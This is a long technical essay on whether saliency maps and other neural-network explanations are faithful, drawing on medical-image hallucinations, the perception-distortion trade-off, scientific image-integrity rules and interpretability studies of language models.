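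Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six such networks for MRI and CT scans. One of their tests searches for a tiny change $r$ to the original image $x$ that greatly changes the reconstruction. If $A$ describes what the scanner measures and $f$ is the network, the test looks for

$$\lVert f(Ax + Ar) - f(Ax)\rVert \ \text{large while}\ \lVert r\rVert\ \text{is small}$$

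The largest change tested on the input to a network called Deep MRI produced an obviously broken picture that a doctor would reject. The smallest change was invisible, but it created false features that could pass for real anatomy. A conventional method given the altered data was unaffected, so the fault lay in the network rather than the measurements.

The second test added small, clearly visible details, such as card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT". Deep MRI reproduced them well, although its training data contained no letters. Another network, Ell-50, erased them. Ell-50 was trained on pictures of ellipses, which makes its failure with letters less surprising, but a tumour might also differ from anything in a training set. Antun and colleagues found that networks that were very stable in one of these tests tended to be very unstable in the other.

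In the third test, the networks received more measurements than they had trained with, which should help. Three networks produced worse images, one stopped improving, and only Deep MRI improved as expected.

These were deliberate stress tests, and the first searched for the worst possible change, so they don't show how often such errors occur in hospitals. Antun and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that large statistical tests might show the errors to be rare.

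Errors also appeared when no one was trying to provoke them. In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, teams reconstructed brain images from scans with three-quarters or seven-eighths of the measurements removed. The organisers withheld the complete versions of 894 scans for checking (Muckley, Riemenschneider et al., 2020, *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*). Six radiologists then compared the finalists' reconstructions of 18 cases with the complete scans, without knowing which team had made each one.

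One reconstruction contained a blood vessel that did not exist, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. Another had a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft, and a third had a false vessel or sulcus (a groove in the brain's surface). Some networks made an abnormality look like normal anatomy, which is probably the most dangerous error because the reader then has no reason to look again.

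The images with false anatomy still scored high on SSIM, the measure of visual similarity. SSIM averages over the whole image, so a small mistake hardly affects it. If a false vessel covers 100 pixels out of 100,000, even a score of zero there lowers the average by only about 0.001. The organisers knew of no automatic way to measure this kind of error.

Yet the team ranked best at showing disease also received the best sharpness ratings in all three parts of the challenge. With seven-eighths of the measurements removed, its average rank was 1.28 and its sharpness rating was 1.89, where 1 is best; the next team had 2.25 and 2.72. In 16 of the 18 cases, the radiologists gave their best rating to the finalist with the highest SSIM. But they had the complete scan for comparison. A doctor who has only the reconstruction can see that it is sharp but can't tell which vessels are real.

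Doctors could often recognise the mistakes that older reconstruction methods made, according to *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and Soni, 2026), a paper from the US Food and Drug Administration. The false features that neural networks add, called hallucinations, are harder to recognise because they look like anatomy. *HalluGen* (2025) describes a circular problem in which researchers need labelled examples to study hallucinations, but experts often disagree about which features are false. It creates hallucinations deliberately so that researchers know which features are false, much as researchers plant cues to test saliency maps.

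### Restored galaxies and an enhanced video

Testing against known answers can also give false reassurance. *Deeper, Sharper, Faster* (2024) describes a network trained to remove blur and noise from galaxy images. The researchers first tested it on James Webb Space Telescope images they had degraded. The restored versions contained no point-like sources that were missing from the originals.

On real observations, the network did produce compact bright points that looked like small sources. Much deeper images, made by combining several observations of the same areas, showed nothing there. The unrestored images were slightly brighter at those places, perhaps because of random noise, faulty pixels or cosmic rays that earlier processing had missed. The network may have sharpened these faults into what looked like objects. If so, the first test missed the problem because its artificially damaged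 images lacked some of the faults in real data.

Enhancement sometimes adds detail that the camera never recorded. In *State v. Puloka*, a triple-murder case in Washington State, a bystander had filmed about 10 seconds of blurry iPhone footage of the shooting. The defence hired an expert who enhanced it with Topaz Video AI and Adobe Premiere Pro, according to Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels*. ZDNET's *In a first of its kind ruling* reports that the new version had sharper edges and 16 times as many pixels. At most one pixel in 16 could therefore correspond to a separately recorded value, and software had to estimate the rest. Enlarging a Grad-CAM map requires even more estimation, because it produces 256 pixels for every original score.

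The court excluded the enhanced video in March 2024. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* reports the court's finding that the video used opaque methods to show what the AI model "thought" should appear, instead of showing with integrity what had happened. The defence could point out that film-makers use the software widely, but the judge looked to forensic video analysts, who had not accepted it, as Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* explains. A court needs to know what the camera recorded, while film-makers can be satisfied with an image that looks right. The judge was also concerned about "a muddling of eyewitness testimony", according to SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024).

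The ruling was based on the method, so it isn't evidence that any particular detail was false. An expert could have tested the software by blurring sharp footage, enhancing it and comparing the result with the original. That would have given some idea of the software's errors but, as with the galaxies, real phone footage might contain faults that the artificial blur left out.

### Why looking natural can cost accuracy

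Better networks may avoid some of these mistakes, but Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that some conflict between accuracy and appearance is unavoidable. Let $X$ be an original image, $Y$ a damaged version and $\hat{X}$ the restoration. Distortion is the average difference between the restoration and the original, $\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X, \hat{X})]$. Perceptual quality is how closely restored images, as a population, resemble real ones. If an ideal judge sees one image and must say whether it is real or restored, the probability of a correct answer is

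$$p_{\text{success}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\text{TV}}(p_X, p_{\hat{X}})$$

where $d_{\text{TV}}$ is a distance between the two populations. If they are identical, the distance is zero and the judge can only guess. Perceptual quality has nothing to do with whether an image matches its own original. A program that ignored its input and returned a random real photograph would have perfect perceptual quality.

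Blau and Michaeli ask how natural restorations can look if their distortion must stay below a limit $D$:

$$P(D) = \min\big\{\, d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}}) \;:\; \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat{X})] \le D \,\big\}$$

The minimum is over all restoration methods, and $d$ can be nearly any measure of the difference between two populations. As the limit tightens, the best achievable $P$ gets worse.

Suppose a lost pixel was equally likely to be 1 or −1. Guessing 0 always gives a squared error of 1, which is the lowest possible average. But real pixels are never 0, so the judge would spot the guess. Guessing 1 or −1 at random looks perfectly natural, but half the guesses are off by 2, so the average squared error is 2.

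| Restored value | Distance from real pixels | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 or −0.5 at random | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 or −1 at random | 0 | 2 |

Similarly, when a whole image is restored, the version with the lowest squared error is an average of all the originals that could have produced the damaged image, so it tends to be blurry. To look real, a restoration has to show just one of those possible originals, often the wrong one.

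The theory applies only when the damaged image doesn't fully determine the original. Otherwise, a restoration could be both perfect and natural. Blau and Michaeli also prove that a better measure of distortion can't reliably remove the conflict. If only one restoration method minimises the measure, its output might match the statistics of real images in one particular setting, but an arbitrarily small change to the setting can end the match. If several methods tie, at least one produces images whose statistics differ from those of real ones.

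Accuracy and natural appearance conflict only when an algorithm is close to the best achievable performance. A poor algorithm can improve on both at once, which may be why the sharpest fastMRI entry was also the best.

For squared error, Freirich and colleagues found the exact cost in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021). As *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives their result,

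$$D(P) = D^* + \big(\max\{P^* - P,\, 0\}\big)^2$$

where $D^*$ is the lowest possible error and $P^*$ is the distance from real images at which the most accurate restoration lies. This distance, called Wasserstein-2, measures how far one population's values must move to match the other's. In the table, $D^*$ and $P^*$ are both 1, so a distance of 0.5 costs $1 + 0.5^2 = 1.25$.

With better data, making an image look natural adds less error. Suppose a measurement gives the pixel's sign correctly 80% of the time. The best estimate is then 0.6 or −0.6, with an average squared error $D^*$ of 0.64, and $P^*$ is 0.4. Perfect naturalness raises the error to 0.80, an increase of 25%, compared with 100% when there is no measurement. In general, perfect naturalness can at most double the squared error, because $P^{*2}$ is at most $D^*$.

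Later researchers connected the trade-off with hallucinations. In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) replaced distortion with a measure of uncertainty from information theory. They proved that perfect perceptual quality entails at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the restoration problem. Researchers can therefore look for hallucinations by generating several restorations of the same image and checking where they differ. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) warns that these uncertainty estimates can be wrong, so a network may produce the same false detail every time with low estimated uncertainty.

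### What carries over to saliency maps

The theorem doesn't apply directly to saliency maps, because it assumes an original image that the damage has partly hidden. Someone explaining a network usually has the whole network and photograph, and can calculate the gradient exactly. They are uncertain about which calculation answers the question, and more data about the photograph would not settle that.

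The theorem also defines perceptual quality as resemblance to real images. The equivalent for saliency maps would be resemblance to the population of correct maps, which nobody has. If correct maps were full of scattered specks, a clean map would have poor perceptual quality in this sense, however much people liked it. A cleaner image can even have worse perceptual quality, since a blurry restoration is free of noise but doesn't look like a photograph.

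The trade-off would apply literally in a narrower case, where a network is trained to predict detailed saliency maps that are slow to compute from coarse ones that are quick to compute. The detailed maps would be the originals, and several of them could fit the same coarse map. Making the predictions look more like typical detailed maps would eventually make them less accurate. Even a perfect prediction would be only as faithful as the slow method it copied.

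The noise experiments are a closer parallel, because in both fields the procedure can supply the structure that people see in the result. In cryo-EM that structure comes from the reference, and in Guided Backpropagation it comes largely from the photograph. Heymann's test closely resembles the randomization tests, but it checks whether real data give a better result than noise, not only a different one.

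Researchers have also tried to measure hallucination in explanations. *CHEM* (2025), a paper on image reconstruction, describes a score that compares the number of edges that appear only in the explanation with the number of edges in the input image. The score would detect invented outlines in a map. But a copy of the input image would get a perfect score because it adds no edges, while a faithful map of a network that responds to scattered pixels could score badly.

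## Which rules for scientific images carry over to saliency maps?

Cell biologists have had rules about processed images for more than twenty years, and most people who break them are not committing fraud. The *Journal of Cell Biology* began taking manuscripts electronically in December 2001. Nine months later, *Figure manipulation* (Rossner, 2002), written by the journal's managing editor, raised the manipulation of digital images with authors and reviewers. The journal started to examine the images in accepted manuscripts. *Avoiding Twisted Pixels* (Cromey, 2010) reports that about a quarter of the manuscripts had at least one figure that broke the journal's rules, but only about 1% had an image that someone had fraudulently altered in a way that affected its interpretation.

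Cromey blames most of the other cases on ignorance and a culture of "data beautification". *Reproducible image handling and analysis* likewise notes that researchers who process images by subjective impression instinctively accentuate their findings. Someone who keeps the crispest of 20 saliency maps is doing much the same thing, without intending to deceive anyone.

Publishing a rule may not change the habit much. In 2006 Rossner reported that the journal's rate had stayed at 25%, even though its screening was well known.

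### What the standards require

Other publishers still use the *Journal of Cell Biology* rule. Elsevier's guidance for its editors, *Allegations of image duplication or manipulation*, adopts it almost unchanged. Authors may not enhance, obscure, move, remove or introduce any specific feature in an image. They may adjust brightness, contrast or colour balance, as long as they don't hide or eliminate information in the original.

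Cromey's twelve guidelines add reasons and practical detail. Scientists should work on a copy and keep the original file. Simple adjustments to the whole image are usually acceptable, changes to one area are questionable, and images that will be compared need identical treatment at the microscope and afterwards. The US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research, paid for a teaching website that includes the guidelines. Images were involved in 4.1% of the office's cases in 1993–94 and 68% in 2007–08.

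Springer's journal policy, *Digital image integrity*, requires authors to define every colour scale and to disclose false colours, thresholds and gamma changes in the figure legend. A gamma change brightens or darkens the middle tones more than the extremes. According to AMED, a Japanese agency that funds medical research, Nature Portfolio accepts changes in brightness and contrast only when authors apply them equally across the whole image and to the controls.

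In December 2021, STM, an association of scholarly publishers, issued recommendations for editors that sort image problems into three levels of severity. According to Science Editor's *Recommendations for Handling Image Integrity Issues* (2022), one of the people who wrote them stressed that editors should mainly consider whether the article's claim still stands, whatever the author intended. According to STM's *Image Integrity*, STM discontinued its image integrity working group in March 2026, but Elsevier still refers its editors to the recommendations.

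Microscopists in the QUAREP-LiMi network have written more detailed checklists. In *Community-developed checklists for publishing images and image analyses*, Schmied, Nelson and colleagues (2023) divide them into minimal, recommended and ideal levels. They want authors to choose representative images, take measurements before preparing the figure, and make the files behind it available.

Forensic examiners go further because a court may have to retrace their work. European and American guidelines both require an unaltered master copy and a log of every processing step, according to *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* (Geradts, van Lierop and Kombrink, 2026). Enhancement must not create information absent from the original.

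The standards disagree on details. The Microscopy Society of America once considered gamma changes generally acceptable without disclosure, while the *Journal of Cell Biology* required authors to disclose them. Cromey also describes a US National Academies panel that failed to agree on rules for image manipulation because every detailed proposal drew an objection that it would not work in someone's field. Bucci (2018), in *Automatic detection of image manipulations in the biomedical literature*, started from the Office of Research Integrity's guidelines and still found few clear-cut rules beyond the obvious bans on deception and fabrication.

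Six principles nevertheless recur: keep the original, adjust the whole image, treat compared images identically, disclose non-linear processing, measure unprocessed data, and show representative examples. Each has an equivalent for saliency maps, though some need changes.

### The original is an array of numbers

For a saliency map, the original is the array of signed scores the attribution method produced, before anyone takes their absolute values or caps, blurs or enlarges the map. The original has 150,528 scores for a gradient map of a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph, but only 196 for the Grad-CAM maps described earlier.

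With SmoothGrad, it is less clear what to keep, because the averaged array already summarizes perhaps 50 gradient maps and hides how much they differed. A similar question arose when STM defined source data as "minimally processed" data. Rossner (2021), in *Comments on STM “Recommendations for handling image integrity issues”*, objected that source data should be completely unprocessed. Schmied and colleagues, however, accept a faithful reconstruction when a microscope produces too much data to store.

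Researchers who make saliency maps rarely need that concession. The 50 gradient maps take up about 30 megabytes at four bytes per score. Researchers can also save the network's weights, the exact input, the code and the random seed (the number that determines the noise), and recompute everything later. A biologist can't image a fluorescent sample again once its dye has faded.

A saliency map should also be displayed at its original resolution. Schmied and colleagues advise authors not to interpolate when they enlarge part of a microscope image, so that readers still see the original pixels. A Grad-CAM map displayed this way would consist of blocks, each 16 pixels wide. It would look cruder than the usual smooth heat map, but readers would not mistake the edge of a block for a boundary that the network had detected.

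### Adjusting the whole map

Cromey illustrates acceptable and excessive adjustments with a picture of a mollusc embryo, whose pixel values run from 11 to 186 on a scale of 0 to 255. Stretching the values so that 11 becomes 0 and 186 becomes 255 increases the contrast without losing anything. Pixels at 150 and 160, for example, become about 203 and 217. Mapping 20 to 0 and 145 to 255 gives a more striking picture, but both of those pixels become 255, so the difference between them is lost.

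So adjusting the whole image uniformly isn't enough, because the adjustment can still remove information. The table applies the microscopy rules strictly to common ways of displaying saliency maps.

| Display step | What the viewer loses | Verdict under the image rules |
|---|---|---|
| Linear stretch | Nothing within one map | Acceptable |
| Absolute values | The sign of each score | Disclose, and show the signed map as well |
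| Cap at the 99th percentile | Differences among the top 1% of scores | Avoid if possible; otherwise report the cutoff |
| Blur | Fine detail | Discouraged; report the filter and its width |
| Threshold | All scores below the cutoff | Report the cutoff; unacceptable if it hides relevant scores |
| Deleting small specks | Selected features | Unacceptable |
| Multiplying the finished map by the photograph | Scores in dark areas | Questionable, because each area gets a different adjustment |

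Some of these verdicts are too strict. A cap, for instance, may make more detail visible than it removes. QUAREP-LiMi's *Image colors and channels* suggests marking clipped pixels in a separate colour while adjusting the image, and printing a linear version beside any image with a gamma adjustment. Both remedies would work for saliency maps. Squaring the scores is also a gamma adjustment, since a pixel with half the maximum score gets a quarter of the maximum brightness.

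Multiplying a saliency map by the photograph is questionable only when it is done for display. Gradient times input uses the same arithmetic, but its product is the quantity the researcher wants to measure. The two pictures may be identical, so the caption has to make clear which one the reader is looking at.

Cromey also discourages software filters for biological images because they can create artifacts. *New Colors for Histology* points out that radiologists routinely smooth CT and MRI scans and adjust their contrast, following objective protocols. This is a useful precedent for saliency maps, since a blur of fixed width, chosen before anyone sees the maps, resembles a radiology protocol. But choosing the width because it makes one map look better is beautification, even if the caption reports the width correctly.

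### The same treatment for compared maps

Saliency maps usually need a shared colour scale when they are compared. Suppose three pixels have scores of $(8, 2, 1)$ in a trained network and $(0.4, 0.1, 0.05)$ in the same network with scrambled weights. Dividing each map by its own highest score turns both into $(1, 0.25, 0.125)$, so they look identical. On a shared scale, the second map is nearly black, and the viewer can see that most of the sensitivity has gone.

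Capping each saliency map at its own percentile can treat the maps differently without anyone noticing. If the 99th percentile is 20 in one map and 2 in another, both maps will still reach full brightness. Cromey warns Photoshop users against the automatic contrast tool partly because it is nearly impossible to report exactly what the tool did. A percentile cap is easier to report, but it also adapts to each picture. A researcher can treat the maps identically by calculating one cutoff from all of them together.

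Even on a shared scale, two maps may not be comparable. Multiplying all the weights and biases in a network's last layer by ten leaves its predicted classes unchanged but makes every gradient ten times as large. One network's map may therefore be brighter than another's only because its scores are larger. Maps from different methods can also be in different units. A gradient is a change in score per unit of brightness, whereas Integrated Gradients measures a change in score. Comparing which pixels each method ranks highest makes more sense than comparing the maps' colours.

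The settings of the attribution method matter more than the colours because they correspond to microscope settings. Choosing a separate SmoothGrad noise level for each image is like changing the exposure for each specimen. In the earlier example with two contrasting pixels, raising the noise from 0.10 to 0.15 changed which pixel ranked first. Two maps made at those levels would suggest a change in the network's behaviour, when only the noise level had changed.

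Using the same percentage for every image does not quite solve this, because Smilkov and colleagues expressed the noise as a share of the image's range of pixel values. Noise of 10% has a standard deviation of 25.5 for an image with values from 0 to 255, but only 10 for a low-contrast image with values from 50 to 150. A researcher can reasonably fix either the percentage or the standard deviation, but has to choose one in advance and state it.

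### Measuring before making the picture

Schmied and colleagues recommend measuring an image before cropping or rotating it, because rotating it by anything other than a multiple of 90 degrees changes the pixel values. Many claims about saliency maps are also measurements, such as the share of importance assigned to the lungs in an X-ray.

Suppose three lung pixels score 4, 3 and 3, and five pixels elsewhere score 2 each. The lung pixels have half of the total score. Squaring the scores raises that share to 63%, and removing every original score below 2.5 instead raises it to 100%.

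Forensic examiners have a similar reason to leave enhancement until last. Geradts and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Macarulla Rodriguez and colleagues used a program called CodeFormer to increase the resolution of facial images. This raised the error rate of a face-recognition system that then analysed the images.

Saliency maps need a check that the microscopy rules don't cover: researchers need to test the version people will see as well as the raw scores. The picture in a cell-biology paper often illustrates a separate measurement that readers can rely on, whereas people often draw their conclusions from the saliency map itself. A good test result for the raw scores doesn't establish that a thresholded version gives the same impression.

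### Which examples are representative?

Cromey wants images to reflect the variability in the specimen, and Schmied and colleagues warn against cherry-picking. The equivalent for a new attribution method is to print its maps for randomly chosen photographs, even when the maps are ugly.

The choice of examples can easily mislead. If one map in ten looks clean, three maps chosen at random would all look clean once in a thousand times. But a researcher who looks through 30 maps has about a 59% chance of finding at least three clean ones, enough for a convincing figure.

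Explaining a single decision involves only one photograph, so a representative map has to be chosen from those produced by different reasonable settings. If the maps at four noise levels highlight a dog's head and the map at a fifth highlights the grass, a map highlighting the head is representative of the five, though the disagreement is also worth showing.

Researchers need to disclose more than the final settings for a saliency map. Forensic examiners keep a fuller record by logging their steps as they work. If researchers logged every map they generated, including those they rejected, readers could see how many they had chosen from. Schmied and colleagues include something similar at their ideal level, where users of command-line software report every command they ran.

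### When AI processes the image

Publishers' newer policies on AI are awkward to apply to saliency maps, because a saliency map comes from an AI system but is also data about that system. STM's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025) addresses a related problem. Its last category covers AI-generated content that authors present as data from other sources, with an exception for research on generative AI, whose outputs can count as research data. The same reasoning applies to the scores in a saliency map, because researchers are studying the network that produced them.

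Different rules apply when a second network cleans or enlarges the map. STM puts AI tools that refine visualisations of research data in a separate category. Springer Nature's *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers* requires authors to disclose in the caption any use of non-generative AI tools to manipulate or enhance an image, so that editors can judge each case. It generally bars images made by generative AI. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) classifies AI use by risk rather than by type of tool, and forbids uses that are opaque or produce unverifiable results.

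The forensic distinction between restoration and generation is more useful for saliency maps than whether a tool counts as AI. Geradts and colleagues describe restoration as reversing a known process, such as blur, within a defined mathematical model, and generation as filling in plausible details. READ's correction for VideoMamba is close to restoration because it uses the network's own mixing weights to return scores to the patches they came from. F-CAM is closer to generation because a second network uses the photograph to draw finer boundaries.

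### No specimen, but a network to experiment on

A biologist can often go back to the specimen, and Cromey recommends taking a new picture when the old one needs too much retouching. But recomputing a gradient on the same network and photograph gives the same array, apart from tiny numerical differences, so repetition can't confirm that the map is right. Switching to another attribution method may not confirm it either, since the new method may measure something different.

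A neural network is much easier to experiment on than most specimens. Researchers can, thousands of times over, scramble its weights, switch off some of its units, change a single pixel, or train a copy on images with a planted cue. But this convenience also makes the selection of flattering maps a worse problem, because researchers can generate another 20 variants with almost no effort. Many of the microscopy rules came about when software made retouching easy, and choosing a flattering map with attribution software is even easier.

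Microscopy's advice to treat some background signal as a sign of authenticity carries over badly to saliency maps. Cromey finds such signal reassuring because specimens and cameras normally produce it, and QUAREP-LiMi's *Ethical image processing* says, "Beautiful images have background and noise!" But the speckle in a gradient map doesn't come from a camera, and random scores with no connection to the network are speckled too. A robustly trained network can also have clean gradients without retouching, so a spotless map is suspicious only if the method normally gives a noisy one for that network.

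### A map that breaks no rules

Suppose a researcher applies Guided Backpropagation to a randomly chosen photograph of a tabby cat, saves the raw scores, stretches them linearly, prints the colour scale and reports every setting. Rossner proposed questions for editors who suspect manipulation. The editor asks for the source data and checks whether the figure represents them accurately. If it does, the paper can proceed to publication.

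This map would pass because the figure would match the saved array perfectly, even though Guided Backpropagation largely redraws the photograph. The distortion happens while the method computes the scores, so the array contains it too.

Forensic examiners distinguish a file's integrity from the authenticity of its contents. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, can show that two copies are identical. But Geradts and colleagues point out that an unaltered file may still contain a composite of several photographs. Similarly, a hash of the saliency scores would show that nobody had changed them, but not that they described the network.

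Display rules are necessary because without the original scores and the processing steps, nobody else can find out whether the picture is misleading. A map that breaks a rule can still be faithful. An undisclosed cap may leave the order of nearly all the pixels intact, and an undisclosed blur might even improve the map.

Cromey's guidelines offer a start on a stronger test, because they call for suitable controls, an understanding of the instrument's limitations, and calibration of intensity measurements against a known standard. For Guided Backpropagation, one control would be a map for a different class, displayed on the same scale. If the maps for "tabby cat" and "sports car" looked almost the same, the outline of the cat would be poor evidence for why the network chose "tabby cat".

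A network with a planted cue can serve as the known standard. Cromey warns that developing a reliable standard is difficult even for measuring brightness. Developing one for attribution is harder. Integrated Gradients passed or failed on Zhang and colleagues' hand-built network depending on the baseline, so a method can pass calibration and still be wrong about the network someone wants to explain.

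## Does the same pressure act on explanations that are not heat maps?

Auditors of large language models look at what makes a single neuron respond, draw diagrams of how components work together, or read descriptions of a model's internal activity. They rarely rely on heat maps of pixels. A picture of what a neuron responds to can be crisp, much like a heat map, but a diagram can appeal by being simple and a description by being fluent.

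Researchers have shown that several of these explanations can be appealing without being faithful. There is much less evidence that people choose explanations for their appeal and end up with worse ones as a result. None of the main studies had people choose among several explanations of one model and then tested whether the favourite was less faithful, so we have no measured correlation between appeal and faithfulness to use in the selection model for these explanations.

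### Pictures of what a neuron responds to

Feature visualization creates a synthetic image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. A program starts from noise and adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation, $a(x)$. The result often looks like static, so researchers subtract a penalty $R(x)$ for unnatural features, such as sharp differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\,\big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

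The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, can change what the picture seems to show. Suppose the activation is $3x_1 - x_2$ and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Without a penalty, the best image is $(1, 0)$, a white pixel beside a black one. With a penalty of $2(x_1 - x_2)^2$, the best image is $(1, 0.75)$, two bright pixels. The second image is smoother, but it no longer shows that brightening the second pixel lowers the activation.

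In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos and colleagues raised a more basic problem. They built circuits into networks that made feature visualization show arbitrary pictures, unrelated to how the neuron responds to photographs. In simplified form, such a neuron computes

$$a(x) = s(x)\,p(x) + \big(1 - s(x)\big)\,q(x)$$

where $s(x)$ is 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. If $p$ detects dogs and $q$ detects flowers, the neuron responds to dogs in every photograph, but the method draws a flower.

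Ordinary networks have no such switch built in. But Geirhos and colleagues found that unmanipulated networks process these synthetic images very differently from natural ones. A synthetic image may therefore activate a neuron by a route that photographs never use. This is a reason to doubt synthetic images whether or not they are clear, but it doesn't show that clearer ones are usually less faithful.

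Messy results can also come from the tool. Researchers once found a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons, an idea called superposition. Cammarata argues in the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the network used in much of the early work. Architectural problems overloaded the late layers, and weak interpretability tools made them look even less coherent. With later architectural improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

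Designers made those improvements to help deep layers learn, so they were not selecting for legibility. Still, the share of neurons that people find easy to interpret measures plausibility, as a rating of heat maps would.

### Features with neat labels

If superposition does occur in language models, single neurons are the wrong thing to label. Many researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. For an activation vector $h$,

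$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i\,d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, the $d_i$ are the patterns and only a few of the strengths $z_i$ are above zero. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. Another language model reads the passages that activate a latent most strongly and writes a label for it, such as "legal language".

Researchers can score a label by showing a language model passages with some words marked and asking whether the marks fall where the latent was active. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A good score means the label predicts when the latent fires.

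Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether good interpretability scores require a trained model. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the activation vector had numbers, with 32 latents active at once. They scored the labels of 100 randomly chosen latents from each autoencoder.

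In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In another control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each token (a word or part of one) a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. So a latent can get a good label even if the network has learned nothing, as long as the same token always enters the network as the same vector.

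The latents did differ between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that divides its activity equally among eight has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract ideas. In random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise with depth.

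Many of the labels from random models may therefore be true. If a latent fires only on the word "serendipitous", a label saying so describes the latent accurately, but it isn't evidence of something the model learned. Heap and colleagues accept that a sparse autoencoder might accurately describe the simple computation that a random network performs, much as an untrained image network's map may correctly highlight the only object in the picture.

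Other results favour sparse autoencoders. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which label scores clearly distinguished trained from random one-layer models. They also cite a study in which sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. In their own experiments, the random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low. They suggest that language differs from chess because many concepts in text appear rarely and coincide with particular words, so some of the sparse structure is already in the input.

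Selection is easier to see here than with neuron pictures, because researchers use label scores to develop better sparse autoencoders. A variant could score higher by learning more latents that fire on single words, even if it learned fewer of the abstract concepts an auditor wants. Heap and colleagues didn't test whether this has happened.

### Circuits small enough to read

A circuit is a diagram of the network components that carry out a task and the connections between them. Researchers find one by removing connections that hardly affect the output, then checking how closely what remains reproduces the whole network's behaviour. The more they remove, the easier the diagram is to read. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper revised in 2026, cites studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts.

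Pruning a circuit resembles thresholding a saliency map, and it can remove components that matter. Suppose a model refuses a request if either component A or component B detects the word "bomb", and both always detect it when it is present. A circuit containing only A or only B reproduces the model's behaviour on every request. Both circuits are as small as possible, but they show different components causing the refusal. Someone who relied on the first circuit and switched off A would find that the model still refused.

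Real networks have such backups too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a "hydra effect", in which removing one component changes little because others compensate. It also reports that Méloux and colleagues searched small models exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in random networks. Many circuits remained after they selected for both faithfulness and small size.

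Some defenders of small circuits argue that scientists routinely prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The position paper partly agrees, but researchers can't use simplicity to decide between A and B. They can sometimes decide with a better experiment, such as an interchange intervention, in which they copy a component's activity from a run on one input into a run on another. If they copy A's activity from a harmless request into the run on the bomb request, the first diagram predicts that the model will comply. But the model refuses because B, which the diagram omits, is still active. Even so, two incompatible explanations can get equally high scores on such tests.

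These findings are mainly about choosing between explanations that fit equally well. They don't establish that smaller circuits are less faithful on average, so the parallel with crisp maps is only suggestive.

### A dead fish in a scanner

The position paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the scan where activity appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 independent tests on pure noise produce about 50 false positives. One simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.005% for 1,000 tests.

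*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random ones. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the main directions of variation in the model's activity correlated at the 5% level with whether the review was positive or negative. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activity, also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen.

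The paper deliberately omits the correction for multiple comparisons and says the correlations probably wouldn't survive it. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because it may be real. A random network still passes on some information about which words a sentence contains, so a probe can learn that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

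The paper distinguishes four ways an interpretability finding can fail:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, random seed or settings, or lacks a statistical correction | The uncorrected correlations in random BERT |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | A straight-line summary of a strongly curved relationship |
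| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | The circuits through A and B |
| Mismatch with the claim | The researcher measured something other than what they claim | Treating a successful probe as proof that the model computes sentiment |

It considers non-identifiability the deepest of these, because more data of the same kind can't fix it.

To catch the simpler failures, the paper recommends running the same analysis on randomized copies of the network. If $T$ is the result for the trained network and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are the results for $B$ random ones, a standard test gives

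$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

Twenty random networks are enough to reach $p = 1/21$, just below 0.05. Suppose a probe is 80% accurate on the trained network, while its accuracy on 20 random ones averages 68% and never exceeds 72%. The result is statistically significant, but the trained network's advantage is 12 percentage points over the random average, compared with 30 over coin-flipping. When the paper applied a similar test to probes, some false discoveries disappeared and the measured effects shrank substantially.

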